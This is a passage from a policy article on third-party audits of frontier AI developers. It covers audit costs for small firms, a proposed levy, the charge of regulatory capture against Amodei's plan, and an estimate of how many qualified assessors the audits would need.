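Audits cost much the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small developer's revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, two a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Desai worries that smaller firms won't be able to afford the process.

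The federal draft deals with most of this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the audits. But a small company can train a dangerous model too, especially as developers learn to do more with less computing power. A levy on the largest companies could solve the problem better by paying for audits of small developers with dangerous models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would hold back its competitors. The criticism deserves serious consideration because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new company can't, and a compulsory wait might help the leader stay ahead.

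But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, and the wait would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would take a big risk by asking for that.

Developers are at least as likely to capture their overseers under the voluntary accord, where they choose their own auditors and face no legal penalty for a bad report. Anyone worried about this should want someone else to pick the assessors, whatever they think of the rest of Amodei's plan.

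### Finding enough assessors

All of these designs need people who can assess a frontier model. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US agency NTIA, described a shortage of qualified auditors some years ago and called for more spending on training. Desai adds that auditing an AI company takes two skills. Technical testers know how to attack a model, and traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records, but few people are good at both.

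The tests are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out how hard it is to build a test that reliably measures what its designers want it to. More auditors alone wouldn't fix this, and a government that required audits too early might get many confident reports based on poor tests.

For frontier developers alone, the number of people needed may be quite small. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, and each audit takes ten people three months:

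6 × 2 × 10 × 0.25 = 30 full-time assessors

Repeating a fifth of the audits would bring the number of assessors to 36. At $1 million a year each, which might be enough to compete with some developers' offers, they would cost $36 million a year, or about 6% of what the levy would raise.

Money wouldn't quickly produce experienced assessors. Many of the best candidates already work for AISI or for the developers. If private auditors hired 36 people from AISI, it could lose up to a third of its technical staff, which would improve the audits but weaken AISI's own testing. Auditors could avoid that problem by recruiting from the developers instead, provided the recruits sold their shares and did not audit their former employers.
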